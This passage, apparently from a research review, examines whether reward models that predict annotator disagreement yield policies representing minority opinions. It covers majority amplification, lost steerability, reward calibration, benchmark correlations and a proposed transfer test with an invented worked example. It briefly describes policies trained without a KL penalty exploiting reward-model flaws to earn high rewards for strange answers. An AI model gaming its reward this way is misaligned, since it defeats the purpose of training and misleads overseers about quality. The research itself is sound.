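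When optimization was weak, the starting model affected the policy more than the labels did. With unanimous labels and β = 0.1, the policies for four of the six dimensions ended on the side the starting model already favoured, whichever pole the reward model rewarded. This also explains the figures near 50% in the β = 0.2 column. Each is an average over runs trained towards opposite poles, so it can be near 50% even if the policy always takes the same side, scoring 100% in one run and 0% in the other.

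### Better calibration could have made these policies more one-sided

The reward models in this experiment were poorly calibrated. If 75% of people prefer an answer, a calibrated Bradley-Terry model has a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The models trained on 75% labels had median gaps between 0.03 and 0.26, which correspond to predicted vote shares of 51% to 56%. Even the models trained on unanimous labels had median gaps of 0.08 to 0.50, or 52% to 62%. They were probably undertrained, because each received only six or seven updates.

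The policy depends on the gap divided by β, so these small gaps preserved the minority view only while β was large. With calibrated reward models, the policies would probably have become one-sided sooner. At β = 0.2, the weakest optimization in the experiment, a gap of 1.10 moves an evenly balanced starting model to 99.6% for the majority answer. The actual policies favoured the majority pole on only 58% of questions at that setting. If a tester trained one policy on these reward models and another on calibrated ones at the same β, the calibrated models could produce the less representative policy even though they predict the vote more accurately. A fair comparison of reward models therefore has to include several values of β.

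The experiment is good evidence that training amplifies a majority, as the theory predicts, but it can't show whether predicting disagreement well helps. Real annotators agree on some questions and split on others, and a good reward model can learn to tell these questions apart. Flipping labels at random gives every question the same expected split, so the reward model had no such differences to learn. Each question also had only one label, and no annotator had a consistent point of view.

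The measurements have weaknesses too. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also trained the policies on full-sentence answers but tested them by the probabilities of the letters A and B. With unanimous labels and β = 0.001, the policies put only 41% of their probability on those letters on average. In the six of the twelve runs where the letters received at least half the probability, the policy favoured the trained pole on 99% of questions, so the finding that the policies become one-sided seems reliable. With these settings, the judge also rejected about a third of the free-text answers as malformed.

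### Losing the ability to take the other side

A policy with a one-sided default could still serve the minority if it changed its position when asked. Developers who plan to use a single policy and give it information about each user depend on this ability. Dierking and colleagues call it steerability, and tested it by telling the model to answer according to one pole, for example by putting individual autonomy first. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both poles.

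Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of the test questions. After supervised fine-tuning on one pole's answers, it was steerable on 0.9% and took the trained side by default on every question. In free text, it could often still argue for a position that it would no longer select from two options. When the instruction asked for the opposite pole, its free-text answers averaged 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance, down from 6.28 at its best.

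Policies trained with a reward model also became less steerable, and a larger β didn't reliably prevent this. In free text, compliance averaged over both instructions fell from 6.28 to between 4.30 and 5.50. The drop depended mainly on how long the policies were trained, and those trained at β = 0.1 were less steerable than those trained at β = 0.001 (4.31 against 5.38). With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the strength of the penalty did matter a lot. Steerability stayed above 80% at a DPO coefficient of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05, although the default was almost completely one-sided at both settings.

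Much of the lost ability was easy to recover. The policies had mostly stopped recognizing which answer matched the requested pole, so Dierking and colleagues trained them further on questions that asked only for that. Steerability rose to 95%, while the policies kept their trained default on 90% of questions. A policy's default and its ability to depart from that default can therefore change separately, so measuring its stance distribution with neutral prompts won't show whether it can still represent the minority when a user asks.

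Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, choosing those on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities of at least 65%. The untrained model took the liberal group's position on 82% of the test questions. Models trained towards either group took that group's position on 93% of questions on average, and steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The drop was smaller partly because steerability started low. The training labels again gave only one side's answer.

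### Changing the objective or the candidate responses

Dierking and colleagues also tried training a policy with their penalty for missing a target stance distribution. They made two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One run rewarded answers that valued competition and success, and set a target for attitudes to authority. The other rewarded indulgence over restraint, and set a target for individualism against collectivism. Both targets divided the answers equally between the two sides and left the neutral point empty.

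At each update, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight prompts. A language model judge rated the answers to relevant prompts on the seven-point scale. Training tracked roughly the last 256 ratings and gave credit to answers whose ratings were appearing less often than the target required. Answers the judge called malformed got less credit than any usable answer, so the policy couldn't improve its score by writing nonsense.

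In both runs, the policy moved towards the rewarded pole on one dimension and closer to the target on the other. This shows that a developer can shape a stance distribution while also optimizing a reward, but Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The reward model was not trained on the dimension with the target, so the reward and the target conflicted less than they would if rewards based on a majority's preferences opposed the target on the same question. The researchers also chose the targets themselves, whereas a test of transfer would take the targets from a reward model's predictions and check the resulting policy against human votes.

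Slocum and colleagues report that training with separate weights on entropy and on staying close to the starting model lets a model represent a wider range of societal viewpoints. Their experiments varied the objective, not the accuracy of the reward model. A wider range of viewpoints also does not necessarily match the distribution in a population. If 95% of people hold the first of two positions, a policy that divides its answers equally between the two is more varied than one that always gives the first, but it is further from the population's views.

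Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created Community Alignment, varied the candidate responses used in training. Training on candidates from ordinary sampling hardly shifted the model, and its win rates stayed near chance. When the candidates took different positions, win rates reached 70% to 90%. So if a policy's opinions don't move in a transfer test, the tester should check whether the candidates took different positions before blaming the reward model or the training method.

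### Reward functions that rank responses differently

An ensemble of reward functions can lead to varied policies only if its members favour different responses. Halpern and colleagues checked for such differences without training any policies. They used the starting model to generate 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, then ranked the responses with every function in an ensemble. The prompts for the MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM ensembles came from PRISM and covered subjects that included values and controversial topics. The prompts for the Reddit summary ensemble came from its own dataset.

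Best-of-N sampling, which chooses the top-ranked of many samples, is a common stand-in for training a policy on a reward function. Halpern and colleagues compared the reward functions' full rankings of the samples, using a correlation that is 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical ones. They found that the functions in each ensemble were distinct. The Reddit functions were the most alike, perhaps because that dataset is small and contains only summaries.

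But noise also lowers the correlation, so two functions with unrelated random errors would look more diverse than two that represented real but overlapping viewpoints. The risk is particularly high here because pairs that the ensemble already predicts correctly provide no training signal for each new function. Training the same function several times with different random seeds would be a useful control. If those copies ranked the responses much more alike than the ensemble's members did, the members' differences would be more than training noise.

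Functions that rank different responses highest might still differ only in how they score length or tone. The rankings alone don't show whether the top responses take different positions, and Halpern and colleagues didn't compare those responses with the opinions of PRISM's participants. Their test therefore supports a necessary condition for transfer, that the functions don't all rank the same response highest, but it doesn't show that the mix of top responses matches the population.

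Raj trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policies on PRISM with corrected and uncorrected rewards, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The correction, PEBS, gives each rater a personal slope and offset. The policy trained with the uncorrected reward collapsed in reward as scored by a judge once its KL divergence from the starting model reached 1.0, while the policy trained with the corrected reward did not collapse. The difference was 2.16 points. The experiment didn't measure the policies' opinions.

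The formula for the best policy suggests a simple reason for the improvement. For one rater with slope α, the offset cancels out, which leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(α · r(y) / β)

Training on the original reward with β divided by α would produce the same policy. PEBS can therefore strengthen or weaken training on a particular person's prompts, but as long as the slope is positive, it can't change which of two answers training pushes the policy towards. The corrected reward may have done better because it weakened optimization. Training on the uncorrected reward with several larger values of β would test this. Raj also proves that PEBS can't change which response best-of-N sampling selects, so everybody would still receive the same one.

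In another experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new policies on them with DPO. For users who were not in the training data, accuracy on preference pairs rose by 8.8 percentage points with Llama 3 and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with Mistral. These gains probably don't come from the personal corrections. A correction with a positive slope doesn't change which answer in a pair scores higher, so relabelling with the uncorrected reward should give the same labels. Training on labels from the uncorrected reward would separate the effect of PEBS from the effect of replacing people's choices with a reward model's. The accuracy figures also measure how the policies rank existing answers, not the positions they take when they write their own.

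### Whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers

Studies of accuracy are further from the question of transfer, but they test an assumption behind it: that a better score for the reward model means better behaviour in the system that uses it. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, examined this for reward models that adapt to individual users. They argue that training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. At each step, the system considers the model's most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

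ln π(token) + λ · r(token)

where r is the personal reward for the response so far and λ sets its influence.

They measured how often each reward model ranked a person's preferred response first. They also measured "policy accuracy", how often the preferred response had the higher combined score above, summed over the whole response. Despite its name, policy accuracy tests only existing responses, not text that the system writes.

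To compare the two measures, they used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of methods and subtracts the share that the two measures rank in opposite orders from the share they rank in the same order. On Reddit summaries, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. In other words, the more accurate of two reward models also had the higher policy accuracy in only about 54% to 66% of comparisons. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. (Raj cites the range of 0.08 to 0.31 as a result on a third dataset, Pref-LaMP, but it comes from the summaries.)

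These correlations are imprecise. The published results include both measures for only eight methods on each of the two datasets. With eight unrelated items, chance typically produces a τ of about 0.29 in either direction. The main PRISM results also use only one preference pair from each of 139 new users. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user scored 77.9% on those pairs but 64.5% on the full test set. Errors of this size push a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be stronger than reported.

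Pref-LaMP is a more direct test because it has text that the users wrote themselves. Rezk and colleagues built it from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred response is the title the researcher chose, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The system then writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures its word overlap with the researcher's title. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. LoRE, LoRE-Alt and PReF are personalized reward models.

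| Method | Reward model accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| Retrieved examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The ordinary reward model was 33 percentage points more accurate than PReF, but the titles produced using the two were almost equally close to the real ones. LoRE-Alt was as accurate as the ordinary model but produced worse titles on average, though its results varied widely between runs. Across all methods, τ between reward model accuracy and word overlap with the real titles was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15. The best titles came from putting examples of the user's earlier preferences in the prompt, without any reward model.

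Pref-LaMP takes its rejected titles from other papers, which probably explains part of this gap. A reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract's subject, which would explain how an ordinary model reaches 85% without knowing the user. A language model that has read the abstract already writes about the right subject, so a reward model's skill at matching titles to subjects adds little. Similarly, a reward model could predict many divided votes from differences in length or format and have no useful effect on a policy's opinions.

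Rezk and colleagues also show why the reward model that guides a system shouldn't be used to evaluate its output. GenARM, a reward model designed to score text token by token, scored the titles it had guided higher than unguided ones in 99.8% of cases with the 7-billion-parameter model. Yet the guided titles had slightly lower word overlap with the real titles than the unguided ones did, 45.2 against 45.5.

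### How far the accuracy studies disagree

*Personalized RewardBench* appears to contradict these results. In that benchmark, the chosen answer meets a list of things that a particular user wants, and the rejected answer is designed to leave them out. The paper reports that accuracy on this benchmark predicts the quality of a policy's answers better than accuracy on PersonalRewardBench, the similarly named benchmark built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, does.

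The test used six general reward models, which received no information about the user. Each one was used to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model and, separately, to train that model with PPO. A larger language model judged the answers against the user's list. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each benchmark's ranking of the reward models and their ranking by the judged results.

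| Benchmark | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena part of PersonalRewardBench | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The correlations are higher than those of the alternatives but still low. With only six models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking can change Spearman's correlation by as much as 0.29, more than the 0.23 gap between 0.14 and 0.37. The paper's narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy don't remove the uncertainty from having so few models.

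The two studies also use different correlation measures. Kendall's τ, recalculated from the published scores, is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO in *Personalized RewardBench*. Rezk and colleagues found values of 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. The results are therefore similar, but Rezk and colleagues describe a weak relationship as a failure, while *Personalized RewardBench* describes a similar one as an improvement over earlier benchmarks.

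Some difference is also likely because reward-guided decoding uses a reward model to score unfinished responses, while best-of-N and PPO normally score complete ones, which are closer to what most reward models were trained on. This can't be the whole explanation, because GenARM was built for unfinished text and did poorly too. *Personalized RewardBench* also uses the same lists of users' wishes to create its preference pairs and to judge the final answers, which should raise the correlation compared with a benchmark based on people's actual choices.

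A reward model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to the quality of the policy it produces. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six reward models, at about 54% on average, but it produced the second-best policy under PPO. The 20-billion-parameter version was about 66% accurate and produced the worst policy, which scored below the untrained model. These PPO runs used β = 0, so nothing penalized the policy for exploiting the reward model's flaws. A reward model that makes few errors on ordinary answers may still give high rewards to strange ones, and a policy trained without a penalty is likely to learn to produce them.

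Both studies measure whether a reward model picks the right response, not whether it predicts the right vote share. Two reward models that assign 51% and 99% to the same answer have the same accuracy, but at β = 1, with a starting model that favors neither answer, they would train very different policies. Neither study recorded which positions the responses took. A system that gave every user the majority's answer could score well in both studies if most users agreed with the majority.

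## Running a direct test of transfer

A direct test compares policies that differ only in the reward they receive. Before training any of them, the tester has to decide what would count as a good result.

### Choosing the target

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three goals a developer might have. Suppose 60% of a population wants to ban cars from the city centre. A policy that met the distributional goal would favour a ban in 60% of its answers. A policy that met the Overton goal, named after the range of opinions acceptable in public debate, would put all the reasonable views into one answer. A policy that met the steerable goal would argue for whichever view the user asked for.

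These goals need different evidence, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. The distributional goal requires a comparison of frequencies, and the Overton goal requires a list of views that people actually hold. The steerable goal requires independent evidence about the requested view, because an instruction can push a model past its target. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model about sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 73.9% when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond. About 31% of Russians chose that option, so the instruction moved the model's probability further from the Russian figure.

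The distributional goal has a drawback on contested questions. Each user sees only one answer, so a policy that matches the views of a divided public gives people one-sided answers at random. A neutral answer may serve them better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a large US study of responses on contentious political issues, in which balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers written for one side. But average approval on either side rarely exceeded 0.70.

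Neutral answers may also leave some views out. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that models with less political slant tended to represent fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). But they tested only seven models, and in a sample that small, two unrelated measures would typically show a correlation about that large by chance.

This objection is about what to deploy. The distributional goal is still the natural choice for testing transfer, because the tester can directly compare the shares the reward model predicts with the policy's. A developer who prefers neutral answers can run the same experiment and check whether the policy gives balanced answers when the reward model predicts a split, and direct answers when it doesn't.

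The human shares should come from the annotators whose labels trained the reward model, or from people recruited the same way. If the annotators lived in five countries and the tester uses a US survey, a mismatch may only reflect the difference between the two populations.

### What the opinion benchmarks can detect

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked US adults. They used it to compare a model's option probabilities with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. OpinionQA is good at detecting when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues call the dataset a probe and warn against optimizing for it, since an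 exact match with US opinion may not be desirable.

GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys and makes the comparison country by country. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Both datasets use fixed options, so neither shows what position a policy takes when it writes a free-form answer.

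The Overton benchmark measures how many viewpoints one answer represents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average.

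This benchmark can detect a view that is missing from an answer, but it doesn't measure how often a policy takes each position over many answers. A policy that argues for each of two views half the time would match an evenly split population, yet each answer would cover only one view. In an automated version of the benchmark, a language model predicts the ratings. This version gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33 on the political questions, compared with 0.23 from human ratings. The human scores of all eight models ranged only from 0.22 to 0.36, so the automated version may be too imprecise to compare similar policies.

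A tester can also use survey questions to compare a reward model with the policy trained on it. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) converts the rewards for a question's answer options into shares, using the Plackett-Luce formula for first choices. A policy trained at β = 1 would have these shares if the starting model favoured no option. The shares depend on the scale of the rewards, so a reward model with tiny gaps between its rewards will produce nearly equal shares however it ranks the options. Elle found that overall agreement with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across seven reward models. Some of that range may come from differences in the scale of the rewards rather than in the opinions they favour.

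### Measuring the stance distribution

Option probabilities take little compute to collect and have no sampling error. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the tester should show the options in both orders and average the results, as Dierking and colleagues did. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that these probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. The tester should therefore also measure the starting model to see how much of the trained model's concentration came from the new training.

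Free-text answers are closer to what users see. The tester removes the options, samples perhaps 100 answers to each prompt at the settings users will get, and has another language model sort them by stance. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to match free-text answers to survey options. The model agreed well with an expert (Cohen's kappa of 0.66) but still made many errors.

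Asking the policy to state how opinion divides is not a substitute for sampling its answers, because a model can predict that people are divided and still nearly always give the same answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the fraction of answers that would have to change for the shares to match. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had an error of 0.185 when it stated the shares and 0.427 when it answered as individual survey participants. Giving every option the same share had an error of 0.271. Ni and colleagues also found that stated shares matched human annotations better than sampled answers did in over 90% of their comparisons.

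The sorting scheme needs categories for balanced answers and refusals. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro presented several reasonable views in 98% of its answers to questions about political opinions. If a judge had to label each of those answers "for" or "against", it would assign stances that the answers didn't take. The tester should report how many answers take no side, then what share of the remaining answers takes each side.

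The sorting model also needs checking against human labels, because its errors can hide a collapse. Suppose it recognizes an answer in favour of a position with probability c₁ and an answer against it with probability c₀. If the true share in favour is θ, the reported share will be

θ · c₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − c₀)

With c₁ = 0.9 and c₀ = 0.8, a policy that favours the position 98% of the time appears to do so only 89% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

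θ = (reported share + c₀ − 1) / (c₁ + c₀ − 1)

This recovers the 98%. The tester estimates c₁ and c₀ from hand-labelled answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval narrower than ten points required about 200 of them. The labelled answers should include some from every policy, because the sorting model may make more mistakes on one policy's writing than on another's.

### Why rated responses need stance labels

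People can like a response without sharing its opinion. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a car ban, and all 50 choose the response in favour of it. Another 20 oppose the ban but choose the same response because it is clearer. A perfect reward model will predict the resulting vote share of 70%. A policy that favours the ban 70% of the time will match the votes but overstate support for the ban by 20 points.

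The tester should label the stance of every rated response and check that each important position appears among the candidates. Many recorded disagreements concern style, so it helps to write every position in the same styles, such as a short and a long version. That way, people don't have to choose between a style they like and a view they share.

Annotators should also state their own position before seeing any responses. The vote shares then show whether the policy reflects what the reward model learned, and the stated positions show whether it reflects what people believe. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) builds a similar distinction into training. Its method attaches a belief to each preference, trains the model to match how common each belief is, and separately trains it to learn which responses people prefer given a belief.

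### The policies to compare

| Policy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Majority labels | A Bradley-Terry model trained on each pair's majority vote |
| All labels | A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote |
| Distributional mean | The weighted average of an ensemble's reward functions |
| Mixture | The same ensemble, with one policy per reward function |
| Shuffled mixture | The same policies, with the predicted splits swapped between prompts |

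An ensemble like the one Halpern and colleagues trained can supply both the mean and the mixture. Pairwise calibration doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, so the tester should put the reward functions on a common scale before averaging them. Otherwise, the function with the largest values will dominate the mean.

All the policies should have the same starting model, training prompts and held-out test prompts. The tester adjusts β separately for each policy until they all reach the same average KL divergence from the starting model, because with the same β, larger reward gaps lead to stronger optimization. The tester then repeats the comparison at several distances. Even at the same average distance, a policy trained with good predictions of disagreement can move further from the starting model on prompts where people agree and stay closer to it where they are split.

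The mixture's distance from the starting model can understate how strongly training changed the separate policies. If the starting model chooses each of two answers half the time, two policies that always give opposite answers can each be far from it, while an equal mixture of them matches it exactly. The average distance of the separate policies is therefore the better figure to match, though the tester should also report the mixture's own distance.

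The shuffled mixture is a control that tests whether the predictions have to be right about particular prompts. Suppose the ensemble predicts that 95% of people favour a car ban and 55% favour school uniforms. The control keeps the majority side on both prompts but swaps the percentages, so policies whose reward functions favour the car ban now answer that question 55% of the time. The tester only changes how often each policy answers, so no retraining is needed. This works only on prompts where at least one reward function favours the minority side, so the comparison with the real mixture should be limited to those prompts.

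The shuffled mixture contains the same total amount of predicted disagreement, but on the wrong prompts. If it matches people's opinions as well as the real mixture does, accurate predictions made no difference. The tester can also swap the percentages on only a quarter or half of the prompts. If transfer is real, the mixture should match people's opinions less closely as more percentages are swapped.

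### What to measure

Let a be the policy's share for a stance on one prompt, estimated from m answers, and let h be the share among n people. The correction for the sampling floor now needs two terms, because the policy's share is also an estimate:

(a − h)² − a(1 − a)/(m − 1) − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

If the tester has corrected the policy's share for judge errors, they should compute the middle term from the judge's raw share and divide that term by (c₁ + c₀ − 1)².

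When there are three or more stances, the tester should also check whether the model leaves any out. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10% over three answers, and a model that splits 70, 30 and 0%. Changing only a tenth of the model's answers would match the group's split, but the model never gives a view that one person in ten holds.

The tester next measures whether the policy's answers vary more on the prompts where the reward model predicts more disagreement. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide. If answers are compared by stance, this chance is 52% for a 60 to 40 split and 96% for a 98 to 2 split. The spread is one minus this chance. The tester correlates the policy's spread with the predicted spread over all the prompts, after accounting for the starting model's spread, because the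 starting model's answers may already have varied more on questions that divide people.

Answer quality needs a separate check, since a policy could match people's opinions but argue for them badly. Raters should compare an answer from the trained policy with one from the starting model that takes the same stance, so that their own opinions don't decide the result. If a language model does the rating, its errors bias the win rate just as they bias a stance share, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows, and the same correction applies.

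### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 120 held-out prompts, each with two possible stances. On each prompt, 100 people have stated their view and each policy has given 100 answers. The prompts fall into three groups of 40, where the majority stance has 55%, 75% or 95% support among people. The first three columns of results show how often each policy takes that stance. The distance is the square root of the average corrected squared difference, in percentage points.

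| Policy | 55% group | 75% group | 95% group | Distance | Correlation of spread | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 17 | 0.0 | – |
| Majority labels | 98% | 98% | 98% | 28 | 0.0 | 64% |
| All labels | 86% | 97% | 99% | 22 | 0.7 | 65% |
| Distributional mean | 85% | 97% | 99% | 22 | 0.7 | 65% |
| Mixture | 57% | 76% | 94% | 4 | 0.9 | 63% |
| Shuffled mixture | 75% | 75% | 75% | 23 | 0.0 | 63% |

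This pattern supports transfer. The mixture is close to people's opinions in every group, and swapping the predictions between prompts raises the distance from 4 to 23 points without reducing quality. The mixture also does much better than the policy trained on the same ensemble's mean, so accurate predictions were not enough without a suitable way to use them.

The policy trained on all the labels shows why the tester needs both a distance and a correlation. Its answers vary more on divisive prompts, which gives a correlation of 0.7. But it takes the majority stance 86% of the time on prompts where people split 55 to 45, and overall its answers are further from people's opinions than the starting model's were.

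On a single prompt, the standard error of a share near 50% is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, for both the policy and the people. A policy share of 57% on one prompt is compatible with a true share from about 47% to 67%. Averaging over 40 prompts reduces the standard error of the difference between policy and people to about 1.1 points. The mixture's two-point miss in the first group could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between the mixture and the shuffled mixture couldn't. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, so the tester should train each policy several times with different random seeds.

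A small pilot could show a correlation that looks like transfer but arose by chance. Suppose an earlier pilot used only ten prompts, with 20 answers per prompt. The policy trained on the distributional mean had a correlation of 0.5 between predicted disagreement and spread, while the majority-label policy had none. Suppose also that the first policy took the majority stance 90% of the time on every prompt. Twenty answers would then contain two minority answers on average, but about one prompt in eight would have none, and about as many would have four or more. If the reward model happened to predict high disagreement on the prompts with four or more, the correlation would be positive.

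With ten prompts, two unrelated quantities have a correlation of at least 0.5 about 7% of the time. A tester who examines four such policies has roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one correlation that large by chance. Drawing 20 new answers to each prompt would expose a chance correlation, because the prompts with the most varied answers in the first batch would not have more varied answers than the others in the second. The tester can also shuffle the predictions among the prompts a thousand times and count how often the correlation reaches 0.5. With 120 prompts, chance correlations rarely exceed 0.2.

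### Failures and how they show

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Training barely changes the stances | Every separately trained policy keeps the starting model's shares |
| The sorting model's errors hide a collapse | It reports a similar minority share on every prompt, but people find almost no minority answers |
| The policy always takes one side on some prompts and the other side on the rest | The shares match when pooled, but repeated answers to any one prompt agree |
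| Balanced answers or refusals replace positions | Few answers take a side, even if the shares among those few match |
| The reward functions differ only in style | The mixture's policies write at different lengths but take the same stance |
| The policy exploits flaws in the reward model | Its reward rises while human ratings of quality fall |
| The result depends on the wording of the prompts | Paraphrases change the shares by more than sampling error |
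| A policy that knows the user's group misrepresents the groups | The total matches, but the shares within each group don't |

The last failure can be invisible in the total. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option, but a model predicts the reverse. Its predicted total of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

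A tester can find some of these failures before training any policy. They can repeat Halpern and colleagues' comparison of how the reward functions rank answers sampled from the starting model, and also label each answer's stance. If every function's top answer takes the same stance, a mixture of policies will probably have the same problem. If one stance hardly appears among the samples, training may not produce enough examples of it to reward.
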